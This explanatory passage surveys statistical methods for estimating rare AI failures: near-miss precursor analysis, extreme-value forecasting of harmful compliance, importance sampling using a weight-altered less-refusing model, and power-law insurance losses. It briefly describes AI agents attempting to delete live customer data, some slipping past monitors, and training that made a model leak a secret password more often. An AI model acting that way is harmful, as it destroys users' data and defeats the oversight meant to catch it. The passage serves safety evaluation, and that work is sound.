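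An assessor can also predict safe operation for only a limited period ahead, a proposal described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). The operator starts with a small deployment, and each period without a failure supports a stronger prediction for the next. This keeps the early risk small, but it can't rule out an accident during the next period.

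### Estimating accidents from near misses

Two years without an accident both count as zero, even if one had many near misses and the other had none. Nuclear regulators also analyze the near misses, which they call precursors. When a safety component fails at an American reactor, analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mark it as failed in the plant's event tree and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to reactor core damage. They class the event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million.

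A company could do the same for its AI agents. Suppose no agent has ever permanently destroyed a customer's data in 10 million tasks. For that to happen, an agent must try to delete live data, the monitor must miss the attempt, a human reviewer must approve it and the backup must fail. Last year the agents made 200 such attempts. Five got past the monitor, and the reviewer stopped four of those. The company restored the remaining customer's data from a backup, which fails in 2% of restore tests. The expected number of accidents is

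200 × (5/200) × (1/5) × 0.02 = 0.02 a year

or one in 50 years. From the clean record alone, the company could say only that the rate was below 3 a year. It would get the same 0.02 by starting from the five missed attempts or from the one approved attempt. But it shouldn't add these figures together, because all three estimate the same risk.

The estimate assumes that the backup fails independently. If the agent can also reach the backup in one attempt out of ten, the probability that the backup fails rises from 2% to about 12%, and the expected number of accidents rises almost sixfold. One faulty update could also disable the monitors of all the agents at once, which is the kind of common shock that Nagaraj and Lee analyse.

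Event trees also include only failures that someone thought of in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Near-miss logs can reveal branches missing from the tree, but some accidents have no precursors. For example, an agent that can make an irreversible payment without approval may go straight from its first mistake to the loss.

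To be useful, a log has to record the number of near misses and, for each one, the software version, what the agent tried to do, what stopped it and which safeguards were left. Salako and Muhammad studied the effect of missing detail in the records of a self-driving car's safety monitor. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs don't record which failure occurred. Their paper shows that an assessor's claims can still be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor makes cautious assumptions to allow for the missing detail.

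The log also can't show what would have happened without the safeguard. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct the outcome without braking, usually in a simulation, and the result depends on how that simulation models other drivers.

Trout and colleagues want the US standards agency NIST to run a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's reporting system for aviation. Pilots' reports have shown how accidents can begin, and AI operators' reports might do the same. However, an analyst can't estimate the rate of incidents from voluntary reports without also knowing the exposure and the probability that an incident is reported.

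### Extrapolating from the closest calls

The method of extrapolating from how close a model came to failing in tests comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure closeness by the probability that a single reply to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request might still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Their method has four steps:

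1. Estimate this probability, *p*, for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in *n* would exceed, where *n* is the size of the deployment.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and the line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel.

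For example, suppose one test query in 100 has a *p* of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 10^(−4). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and extending the line shrinks it by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 100,000 should then have a *p* of at least 10^(−1.8), or about 1.7%. A developer whose worst test query succeeded once in 10,000 tries should expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that succeeds about once in 60.

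Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

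Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller experiment with full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. However, that experiment estimated probabilities by sampling 100 or 500 replies to each query, so it could measure only fairly large probabilities, which leave less room for error.

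Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test set, so they have not shown that the line stays straight for billions of queries. The forecast also depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such methods use only a small part of the sample. Here, even a test of 1,000 queries gives only ten points for the line.

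*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* later found a more serious problem when it applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. Part of the error in such forecasts is chance, and part arises because the tail of the scores bends away from the fitted line. But the test may also lack a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment. In one of the paper's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, though a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, and a line fitted to the other prompts' scores could not have predicted the damage they did.

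The paper proposes training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. In a run without the safeguard, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method has not been tried on models with more than 8 billion parameters, a small size by current standards.

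### Oversampling the dangerous cases

Importance sampling makes failures common enough to count, then corrects for having done so. Suppose 1% of the assistant's sessions let it delete files that have no backup. In a test of 10,000 ordinary sessions, only 100 would be of this type. The company could instead make them half of the test and give each failure in them a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the 5,000 risky sessions produce 10 failures, the estimated rate for real use is

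10 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 2 per 100,000 sessions

An ordinary test of the same size would probably have found no failures at all.

The weights depend on the 1% figure for the share of sessions that are risky. If the true share is 3%, the failure rate is three times as high. The estimate also depends on the company being right about which sessions are risky. If the 5,000 ordinary sessions in the test had no failures, the rule of three implies that their failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or 60 per 100,000, which is 30 times the estimate.

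Engineers have used the method to test automated vehicles, as in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues apply it to a language model's replies. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, then sample replies from this unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain reply, they count that reply as a thousandth of a reply.

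Testing a model with only one reply per request is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave one reply to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it gave 10,000 replies to each. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 replies with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply. For one request to the model Phi-4, it was 5 in a trillion, but for a rewording it was 1.5 in a thousand. Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the set at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which makes the test easier than predicting the reply to a new kind of request.

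The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It can also fail without warning if the unsafe version never produces the original model's rarest failures. Nobody can check an estimate of 5 in a trillion against 10,000 ordinary replies. An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), used importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger a rare output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that such searches often find nothing for the rarest outputs and return an estimate of zero.

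Parulekar and Liu instead break the rare event into stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has occurred. If each of nine stages has a one in ten chance of following the one before, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion. They tested this on very small models, where the event was a single rare word or symbol. Their method usually had less bias than an older one that tended to overestimate, but the older one could do better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. An assessor estimating the risk of a catastrophe may well prefer the method that overestimates.

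### When a few losses dominate the average

Even a good estimate of how often accidents happen leaves their severity. The company's insurer assumed an average cost of $20,000 per incident. This is reasonable if most incidents cost roughly that much, but in many kinds of insurance a few huge losses make up much of the total. A common description of such losses is the power law:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

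Here *m* is the smallest loss, and a lower exponent α means that large losses are more common. The average loss is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1. At 1 or below, there is no finite average. With a smallest loss of $10,000, the average changes as follows:

| α | Average loss | Average payment if the policy covers at most $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | $30,000 | $28,000 |
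| 1.2 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| 1.1 | $110,000 | $47,000 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | $56,000 |

Changing the exponent from 1.2 to 1.1 nearly doubles the average loss, but it may take many years of records to detect the difference. With an exponent of 1.2, incidents that cost over $1 million account for 40% of the expected loss, but only one incident in 250 is that large. A company with 12 incidents a year would see one about every 21 years, and in most years its average loss per incident would be well below the expected $60,000.

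Twelve incidents are also too few to determine the exponent. If the best estimate were 1.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 2.5, so the average loss could be anywhere from $17,000 to infinity. With 100 incidents, the interval would still allow averages from $22,000 to $55,000. A policy limit makes the insurer's forecast much less sensitive to the exponent, as the last column shows, but the company or its customers bear the losses above the limit.

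An analyst would have trouble assembling even 100 losses, because public incident databases rarely give amounts of money. Insurers have some figures in their claims files, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they pool them. Past claims may also understate future losses. The worst AI incidents appear to be getting more severe, according to Trout and colleagues, whose examples range from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single defect could cause thousands of claims at once. A power law fitted to separate small claims would contain no information about such a loss.
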